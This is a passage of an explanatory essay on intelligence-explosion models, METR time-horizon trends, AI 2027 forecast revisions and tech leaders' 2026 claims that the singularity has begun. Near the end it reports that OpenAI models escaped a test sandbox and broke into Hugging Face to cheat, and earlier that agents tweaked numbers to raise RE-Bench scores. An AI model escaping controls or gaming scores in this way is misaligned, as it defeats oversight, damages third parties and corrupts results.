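| Chip technology | Many months to bring new designs into factories and print chips | 65% | 75% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 90% | 10⁵ times |

The production loop is the most likely to speed up because twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones. If they also improve robot design, output more than doubles each time the inputs double, unless raw materials become too scarce. But it is also the slowest loop to get going. An intelligence explosion could therefore be very likely in the long run and still take many years to become noticeable.

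Davidson and colleagues consider a "bumpy" scenario fairly plausible. Software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows, and progress takes off again when the hardware loops become strong enough. Someone in the lull might reasonably conclude that the singularity had failed to arrive. They also describe a scenario in which software and chip design are never enough, and progress starts at about the pace of the early 2020s and gradually becomes extremely fast.

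The loops can also reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, where higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and only 5 per cent of research elsewhere produces a mathematical singularity within six years.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

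In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines might approach human intelligence, but objects that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect the growth that is supposed to follow. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. A billion dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to sustain Moore's law became eighteen times less productive.

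But r can be above 1 even when ideas get much harder to find. An eighteenfold increase in effort is about 4.2 doublings. If chip capacity doubled every two years, in line with Moore's law, it doubled about 21 times in the same period, or five times for each doubling of effort. Davidson and colleagues give the same figure for computing power per dollar. Thorstad's example of declining productivity therefore implies an r of about 5. The figure would be lower for AI researchers alone, because the effort here included spending on equipment as well as people.

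Thorstad has a better argument about how long fast growth can last. The philosopher David Chalmers had defended the intelligence explosion by pointing out that Alan Turing was only somewhat more able than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this describes one moment at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Measurements of r have the same weakness. They come from a short period of the field's history, and a long explosion would need r to stay above 1 through dozens more doublings. Davidson and Houlden do let r fall, but they are guessing how quickly.

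The two sides are partly arguing about different sizes of explosion. Thorstad attacks the idea of machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He says that such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and nothing in Good's paper justifies the word "unquestionably". Davidson and Houlden's forecast of three years of progress in one year is a much smaller claim, and it could come true even if Thorstad is right to reject the larger one.

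Thorstad also argues that enormous increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. Ord points out that these ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so when the rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially. There may be no fact about which scale is right for intelligence. That weakens Thorstad's argument, but also any argument for an explosion that depends on the steepness of a chart. A finite-time singularity depends less on the choice of scale, because if a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm.

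### Experiments, coordination and delay

Thorstad warns that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of a job becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the job gets done only ten times as fast. In AI research, the slow part might be testing ideas, which requires scarce computing power.

Davidson and Houlden assume that labour can partly make up for a lack of computers. In their formula, a hundred times as much labour on the same computers counts as ten times as much research. More labour always helps, but each addition helps less than the last. Extra researchers would eventually add nothing if each discovery instead required a fixed amount of computing, and the formula can't show which assumption is right.

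Whether a software explosion is possible depends largely on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems. Suppose a useful experiment needs a hundredth of the computing used in the largest training run, and a company divides its computing equally between experiments and training. It can then run a hundred experiments for each training run, however many AI researchers it has. More efficient software reduces the computing needed for both, so the ratio stays the same. Chan and colleagues report that, according to the limited data available, a software explosion is impossible under these conditions.

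They also give a reason to doubt that the conditions hold. Researchers can already learn something about large systems from very small ones, and better methods might let them rely on small tests more. But small tests may miss what matters at the largest scale, and Chan and colleagues consider the question open. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, are more optimistic that researchers could find ways around costly experiments and long training runs.

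Training a leading AI model can take three months or more, which is a problem for a theory in which software doubles every few days. Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training instead of improving the models. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, and the results hardly changed. They also note that companies can improve an AI model without repeating its main training.

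Adding researchers may stop helping even if there are plenty of computers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let them do more of this work at the same time.

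Trammell argues that the outcome depends on how fast such tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual model is right. If they improve faster than the technology itself but more slowly than the number of researchers, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automating research may raise the growth rate once but not keep it rising. An r above 1 in the historical record is therefore not enough to predict an explosion. Trammell still expects one, but says that researchers have barely studied the number needed to predict when it would happen.

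People can cause delays too. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, check that they are safe or assess the legal risks. A two-month safety review after every major improvement would keep six steps a year from becoming sixty, whatever the value of r. Outside the AI companies, progress depends on laboratories, supply chains and regulators, a point close to More's 1998 argument about slow institutions. AI software could improve a thousandfold in a year while the drugs it designed were still in clinical trials.

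### Very fast change without a jump

The model's equation is smooth. When r is 2, the first doubling takes a year and the eleventh takes 11 days, but the same rule produces both. The rate might still change suddenly when AI replaces human researchers, depending on how it replaces them. Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which the speed-up builds gradually over five years, and reached the same broad conclusions.

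Ord thinks even the infinity comes largely from treating a step-by-step process as continuous. An AI system has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls this delay the generation time, and proves that growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero. In Solomonoff's model, the 27th doubling takes less than a second, and somebody would have to design, manufacture and install a new set of chips in that time.

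If the generation time can't fall below three months, progress can still be very fast. Suppose one generation doubles the quality of the previous generation's software, the next multiplies it by four, the next by eight, and so on. Software is then about a thousand times as good after one year and 69 billion times as good after two. Like Kurzweil's double exponential, this growth never reaches infinity.

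Ord considers it plausible that an explosion would pass through several phases. Growth would start as an exponential at the speed of human research, then accelerate as machines took over and generations got shorter. Once the generations couldn't get any shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, and it would finally level off as the software approached its limits. Neither the start nor the end of the acceleration would have to be abrupt. But if people outside the company could use only the finished models, released every few months, each one would look to them like a jump.

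## The AI 2027 scenario and the trend behind its dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. It describes an intelligence explosion like Good's and gives dates for it. As the Croatian news site tportal summarizes it in *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*, AI learns to program without human help in 2027, takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent. In the darkest ending, it destroys humanity.

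The group estimated the date of such an event by dividing it into milestones, beginning with an AI that codes better than the best humans. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this "superhuman coder" as an AI that a company could use to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, using 5 per cent of its computing power. Each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 engineers could therefore run 3,000 agents, which would do the coding work of 90,000 engineers as good as its best one.

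A superhuman coder might not be good at deciding which experiments are worth running. That ability comes with a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, after which a company would have little use for human researchers. The scenario puts the superhuman coder in March 2027 and has the later milestones follow within months. Their actual pace would depend on the returns to research, but the date of the first milestone depends mostly on a trend in the length of tasks that AI can do.

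### Measuring AI by the length of a task

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced this measure at METR. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and paid skilled professionals to do most of them against the clock. Picking out a shell script from four file names takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a financial program thirtyfold takes eight hours. The researchers then gave the same tasks to AI systems, about eight times each, and fitted this formula to the results:

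p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the AI succeeds, t is the time a human takes, and β measures how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h, the AI's time horizon, is the length of task it completes half the time.

The horizon for 80 per cent success is about a fifth as long. Under the formula, an AI with a one-hour time horizon has an 80 per cent chance of completing a 12-minute task, 36 per cent for a two-hour task and 20 per cent for a five-hour task.

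The hour in a one-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An AI's chance of success on a particular one-hour task can also be well above or below 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

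Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had grown from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling every 207 days, or about seven months. The table lists later measurements.

| Date of METR's figure | AI system | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 1 hour |
| April 2025 | o3 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
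| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | between 5 and 66 hours |
| November 2026 | best public models | up to 27 hours |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with METR's David Rein. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports the range for Claude Opus 4.6, which is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. If an AI succeeds at nearly everything in the test, it's hard to tell from the results where it would start to fail. That range, from 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings, or about two years of progress at one doubling every seven months.

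In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026), but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then built a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used that set and found horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months.

The change of tasks affects comparisons between the first and last time horizons in the record. Going from one hour to 27 hours takes 4.75 doublings, and the two reports were 20 months apart, so the horizon doubled every 4.2 months on average. The doubling time from a trend fitted through many models may differ slightly from this figure, especially when the first and last measurements come from different tests. Kwa and colleagues were also more confident about the trend's slope than about any one model's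 horizon, because a test that is too easy raises every model's score together.

### When AI could do a month's work

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times 27 hours, or 2.63 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI reaches it nine and a half months after November 2026, compared with over eighteen months at the older rate of seven months per doubling.

The trend might also speed up. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The next three doublings then last 3.6, 3.2 and 2.9 months, and AI reaches a month's work after 8.7 months.

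| Length of the next doubling | Later doublings equally long | Each later doubling 10 per cent shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | September 2027 | August 2027 |
| 7 months | June 2028 | April 2028 |

With so few doublings to go, the length of the doubling time affects the date far more than whether it shrinks. Requiring AI to succeed at month-long tasks 80 per cent of the time would also push the date back, because the fivefold difference between the two horizons adds another 2.3 doublings. These would take eight months at the faster rate and sixteen at the slower.

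In 2025 Kwa and colleagues expected a month-long horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Three of the four dates in the table fall before that range. The pace has surprised METR's staff too. On 14 January one of them made forecasts for 2026, and a month later she wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that those for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

### From a trend to a superhuman coder

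Lifland and Jurkovic built two models in April 2025. The simpler one extends METR's trend to the task length required of a superhuman coder. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent reliability. Its central estimate of the doubling time is 4.5 months, between METR's long-run figure of seven months and the 3.5 months METR had found since 2024.

The model also needs a threshold for when an AI counts as a superhuman coder. Lifland thought such an AI would have to manage real projects that take the best people about six months. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and the people it times know less about the task than a company's own staff do. He therefore set the threshold at a horizon of ten working years on METR's tasks, with an 80 per cent range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic set it at only a month and a half.

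They then had to decide whether the doubling time would change. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance that it would stay constant, 45 per cent that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the last, and 10 per cent that each would take 10 per cent more. The table projects each case forward from March 2025, assuming that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and nothing else affects progress.

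| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Shrinking doublings | Constant doublings | Lengthening doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (250 hours) | 10 | 2027 | 2028 | 2031 |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 2028 | 2031 | 2039 |

The curve hardly affected the dates for a month's work from November 2026, but it moves these dates by up to eleven years because the forecast covers many more doublings.

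The forecast then adds about four months for making the AI 30 times faster and cheaper, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models than the ones they've released. It also includes faster progress as AI begins to help with research.

The other model, to which Lifland gave more weight, starts from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which METR had timed experts for up to eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to the best AI scores and concluded that AI would match the very best people on five of these tasks in 2026. They then listed what such an AI would still lack in a real company and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at 2024's pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates.

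| Gap between the test and real work | Lifland (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Very large bodies of code | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no automatic scoring | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills particular to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Greater speed and lower cost | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 14.7 |

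Lifland's figures add up to about three and a half years and FutureSearch's to more than six. The two forecasts differ most on work without automatic scoring. Lifland thought an AI that could complete huge projects with a score to guide it would already have most of the skills needed to work without one. FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents had checked their scores on RE-Bench about ten times as often as human experts did, and often made progress by adjusting numbers until the score improved.

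These gaps would close faster than the totals suggest if AI sped up research along the way. Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would make software progress 8.5 times as fast. If AI made it 1.1 times as fast at the start, the model was meant to put the speedup at 1.87 times halfway to the milestone, but a programming error made it 3.06 times. Because the model attributed half of all progress to software and half to more computing power, overall progress at that point was twice as fast as in 2024 instead of about 1.4 times as fast. In December 2025 the authors reported that the error had moved the model's central date by about nine months.

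The original forecasts for the superhuman coder were as follows, with 80 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Forecast of April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time-horizon trend | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| RE-Bench and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

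The scenario used 2027 because it was among the most likely single years in every model. But none of the overall judgements has 2027 as its median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes well before the median. Someone who knew only the title *AI 2027* could easily have mistaken one for the other.

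### Arguments about the curve

Critics of the model objected especially to the shrinking doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, they take 4.5/(1 − 0.9), or 45 months, in total. Counting from March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, just as population became infinite in 2026 in von Foerster's formula. The starting horizon doesn't affect the date, which would be the same even if the best AI of March 2025 had been able to do only one-second tasks.

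Lifland replied that anyone who changes the starting point should also change the curve. He thinks shrinking doublings are more plausible at long horizons, because for people the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. There would be much less reason to expect shrinking doublings from an AI limited to one-second tasks. In May 2025 he changed the model so that the chance of shrinking doublings starts lower and rises with the horizon. This moved the simpler model's central date five months later.

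That reply deals with the odd result, but it doesn't show that each doubling takes less time than the last. METR tested the idea on models released between 2019 and March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. Later figures look more favourable to Lifland. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and METR's latest figure is about 110. But companies were also greatly expanding the training of AI as agents in those years, which Lifland and Jurkovic mention as a possible cause. Such an expansion could speed up the doublings once, without making them keep getting faster. The record so far fits both a one-time increase in speed and a continuing one, and the two lead to very different dates for a ten-year horizon.

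One critic who examined the model in detail also questioned the logistic curve for RE-Bench. A logistic curve needs a ceiling, and the forecasters had guessed about 2, when the best AI score was 0.6. They agreed that this was a guess but thought it was better than fitting no curve. They said that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moves the date by about half a year. METR refuses to fit logistic curves to its time horizons because tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings when growth shows no sign of slowing.

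The same critic showed that a graph the group had posted on social media did not match the typical path in its own simulations. The group apologised. It also dropped one of its arguments for shrinking doubling times, which concerned the gap between companies' public and internal models, and conceded that RE-Bench perhaps shouldn't be in the forecasting model at all.

"We've been accused of relying too heavily on extending straight lines on graphs," AI Futures Project wrote in *Beyond The Last Horizon*, adding that a straight line is still a great place to start a forecast. By August 2026, the group was less committed to this particular line. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to replace human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be.

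### Later, then earlier again

The group has revised its dates at least five times since April 2025, and has also changed the milestone.

| Revision | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | February 2029 or March 2030 (Lifland's two models) |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
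| August 2026 | Automated coder | slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

In May 2025, Lifland's date from the simpler model moved from August 2027 to February 2029. Thirteen of those eighteen months came from better accounting for how research gets harder as easy discoveries run out.

The December revision used a new model and a new milestone, an "automated coder" so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese technology editor 一色 says the new model accounted for shortages of electricity and chips and delays in building data centres, and predicted superintelligence in July 2034. tportal reports that Kokotajlo attributed the revision to somewhat slower progress than in the scenario. His own rough estimate was now around 2030.

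Within months the dates moved earlier again. According to AI Productivity (2026), Kokotajlo moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because a new version of METR's test showed faster progress. In August the group added evidence from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers, but its dates hardly changed.

The November revision was much larger. METR had studied the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks and found that scores for its models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor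 of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that before 2028 AI will be able to do all white-collar work. This goes further than the original forecast in April 2025, when Lifland's overall central date for an AI that only had to write code was 2030.

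The group reached the new date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027. A graph of how much of its research Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and programmers' reports of how much AI speeds them up give mid-2028. The group also looked at only the simulated futures from its existing model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, and the central date in those is February 2027.

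Much of the evidence comes from a single company, which makes the agreement less impressive. The February date has the weakest support. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the boldest, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was less than 4 per cent. The filtered forecast therefore relies on a small and unusual set of futures from a model that had just failed a test. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because the acceleration then had to be more gradual.

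In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thinks the group was right to move its dates earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He worries that some people are overreacting, but he thinks forecasters should have made many of these changes months ago, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their pace.

### Tests and real work

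A time horizon predicts the arrival of a superhuman coder only if AI that does well on METR's tasks also does well on real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the measure shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. A computer can score every task, few punish mistakes, and none involves working with other people. He also thinks that METR timed too few people and that they were too unlike other workers.

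Kwa and colleagues had looked into part of this objection by scoring their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. They found that AI did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but was improving at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. If that holds for real work, Witkin's objection implies later dates but the same rate of improvement.

Companies have since begun to publish figures for their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed real research tasks without help.

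| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' time horizon on this work was therefore a little under three hours in October, about a ninth of METR's figure of 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such figures as proof that the famous charts are badly misleading about both the present and the future. He says that at 80 per cent reliability, the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

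The two sets of figures may be closer in level than they look. OpenAI's tasks are timed for people who know the company's code, whereas METR times outsiders. On a few problems in METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At that ratio, a three-hour task for an OpenAI researcher would take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours, and METR's figure of 27 hours lies within that range. If the ninefold gap is real, it equals 3.2 doublings, or a delay of about eleven months at METR's current rate.

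OpenAI's table also shows rapid growth at lower reliability. In October its agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete at the same success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam's point about the 80 per cent horizon is more serious for *AI 2027*, whose models require that reliability. An AI can become able to do much longer tasks some of the time while people still have to check all its work.

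Progress is also uneven across kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. METR's November report included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which AI models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Such work matters little for a superhuman coder, but a superhuman AI researcher would have to do something close to it.

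### Asking researchers for a date

Most AI researchers have given much later dates. In late 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Grace's team asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The team asked others the same question about occupations instead of tasks, and their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

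An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was 69 years later. Perhaps people asked about occupations thought of surgeons and judges, while people asked about tasks thought of things a computer might do. The change of wording shifted the date far more than all of the AI Futures Project's revisions combined.

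The answers are also unstable over time. A similar survey a year earlier gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so the dates moved 13 and 48 years closer. The 2023 survey is three years old, and its respondents answered before METR had published any time horizons.

In April 2025, the three professional forecasters from FutureSearch, who had METR's results and a precise definition of a superhuman coder, gave 2033 as their central date for its arrival. That is three years later than Lifland's date and much earlier than the researchers' 2047. But a superhuman coder only has to write software, so all three forecasts could be right.

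## The claims of 2026 that the turning point has come

In 2026, while the AI Futures Project was moving its dates back and forth, several technology company leaders said that the singularity had already begun.

| Speaker | Date in 2026 | Claim | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, head of the AI developer xAI | January, and twice in July | We are in it | AI is superhuman at many things |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | 20 May | We are in its foothills | Progress of AI agents |
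| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | 25 July | We are in it | AI that he once only joked about |
| Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe | 19 August | It began on 1 January | A bend in long-run business trends |
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | 17 October | It began this year | AI is speeding up science |

Musk made the first of these claims in January, when he said that "we have entered the singularity", according to *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026). He repeated it on X on 22 July. About a week later he added that AI was "already superhuman at many things", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). But pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for fifty years. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, say that AI far exceeds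 people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. Being superhuman at "many things" is therefore little evidence that the singularity has begun until someone specifies which tasks count.

Hassabis claimed the least. Against Moloch's *AI Radar #27* quotes him imagining people looking back and realising that "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity", which implies that the singularity itself is still ahead. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that Hassabis also called the progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal.

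Stripe's founders became more definite during 2026 that the singularity had begun. In February, according to TBPN Digest's *Stripe Collison brothers reveal 34% growth, tender offer* (2026), they said the first quarter of 2026 might turn out to be the first of the singularity. On 29 April, in Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote*, Patrick Collison welcomed his audience to "day 119 of the singularity" and admitted to being a bit tongue in cheek, "but only a bit". By August, Stripe (2026) had written to investors that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" and that it had operated on that basis since.

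"Decided" is accurate, because no measurement identifies New Year's Day as the date. Stripe called the term fuzzy and perhaps overworked, but FT Alphaville's *The silicon god delusion* still criticized woolly notions "stated with axiomatic certainty". The letter also had a commercial purpose, as Primack and Lawler (2026) note in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*, because Stripe used the supposed singularity to argue for remaining a private company.

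In May, Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gave a better than 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could build its own successor with no human involved. Five months later he told the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). When he published the lecture, in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026), he wrote more cautiously of its "early stages". The May forecast and the Bangkok claim are compatible because they are about different kinds of singularity. The forecast is about Good's self-improving machine, and the Bangkok claim is about faster science.

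### Altman's gentle singularity

Altman had been moving toward this claim for a year and a half. In January 2025 he posted that he was near the singularity but that it was unclear on which side. His June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", argued that humanity had passed the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. It described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which AI was helping people build better AI. He distinguished this from an AI rewriting its own code with complete autonomy.

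Altman was blunter in July 2026. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said on the podcast *Relentless*, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He said he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment over lunch "in a very not-serious way". But he also described the whole transition as a single exponential on which no one moment feels like a tipping point.

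Those two statements are consistent only if the singularity is a long period with no definite start. An exponential curve has no special point, so its shape does not distinguish July 2026 from June 2025 or from 2015. Altman may have meant that AI had reached a level that mattered to him, as the lily pads in Kurzweil's parable eventually matter to the owner of the lake.

A gentle singularity is also hard to disprove. Months that each look much like the last, with somewhat better AI, would fit the theory, but they would also fit a world where AI improved steadily for ten years and then levelled off. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) observes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that people could treat every new ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

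### The replies

Shivam collects the answers that several researchers and writers gave Business Insider about Altman's claim. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, did not think Altman believed it. Altman had recently said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which would be an odd forecast if machines were already improving themselves. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity".

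Yampolskiy's reply is correct on any definition of the singularity that requires a change in the course of progress. But in the sense Bostrom once called verticality, "singularity" means very rapid progress, so the dispute with Altman is about how rapid progress must be to qualify.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in every area, had effectively been achieved. He later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week. The two views are compatible if he thinks, as Max More did in 1998, that human-level machines will not lead to runaway growth.

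Bostrom compared the moment to falling into a black hole, and thought it might be impossible to know from inside when one crosses. If he is right, neither Altman's feeling of being in the singularity nor a sceptic's feeling that life is going on as usual is evidence of whether it has begun. A Stripe annual letter, quoted in StationLM's *Cheeky Pint*, similarly describes a path that is "locally smooth" although the possible futures change dramatically at a threshold.

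Bostrom himself saw only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, because current AI systems do not keep learning from their work. He compared using one to working with a brilliant and very well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". This judgement is more useful than the black hole comparison because researchers can test whether an AI system retains what it learned from earlier work.

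James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of AI, was the only person in Shivam's account who agreed with Altman. He concluded that AI had "slipped from our control", citing an incident that OpenAI had disclosed a few days before the podcast. During a test of hacking skills, with safeguards deliberately reduced, OpenAI's models escaped from their closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the attackers over several days.

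The incident shows that AI can escape from a particular set of controls and do damage. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, neither of which happened. He also said that OpenAI could still shut the models down. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, classed the behaviour as reward hacking, in which a system pursues the score it was given in ways nobody intended. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, said more generally that AI systems "do not want anything" of their own.

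Good's argument doesn't require machines to have independent purposes, although these objections assume that a turning point does. A machine that designed better machines only because engineers told it to could start an intelligence explosion. So Barrat's evidence doesn't establish the singularity, but the absence of independent goals doesn't rule it out. On Good's account, an intelligence explosion depends on how much of the design work machines do and whether each improvement makes the next one easier.

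The psychologist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term. Stripe and Clark did at least name something measurable.

### Stripe's new businesses

Stripe's claim rests on a sharp rise in new firms. According to Kahn, the number of companies formed through Atlas, a Stripe service that helps founders incorporate, has more than doubled since January. New sign-ups to Stripe rose 50 per cent in a year, the largest increase the company has seen. The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50 per cent more than the median 2025 business had at the same stage.

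These numbers are large, but a turning point requires a change in growth. The obvious way to check for one is to compare them with the previous year's numbers.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in companies formed through Atlas | 41% | more than 100% |
| New businesses compared with the previous year's | grew about 50% faster | earned 50% more (median) |
| Growth of Stripe's business | 34% (payments handled) | 41% (net revenue, first half) |

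The figure of 41 per cent for Atlas comes from *Stripe Atlas startups in 2025*, and the other figures for 2025 are Stripe's own. Only the first row shows a clear change of slope. In the second, each year's new businesses are doing about 50 per cent better than the last year's, as in steady exponential growth, although the two figures measure slightly different things. Collison had already reported in an earlier post, *Atlas Year*, that the median Atlas company was earning 39 per cent more than a year before. The third row compares payments with revenue, so the seven-percentage-point difference may mean nothing.

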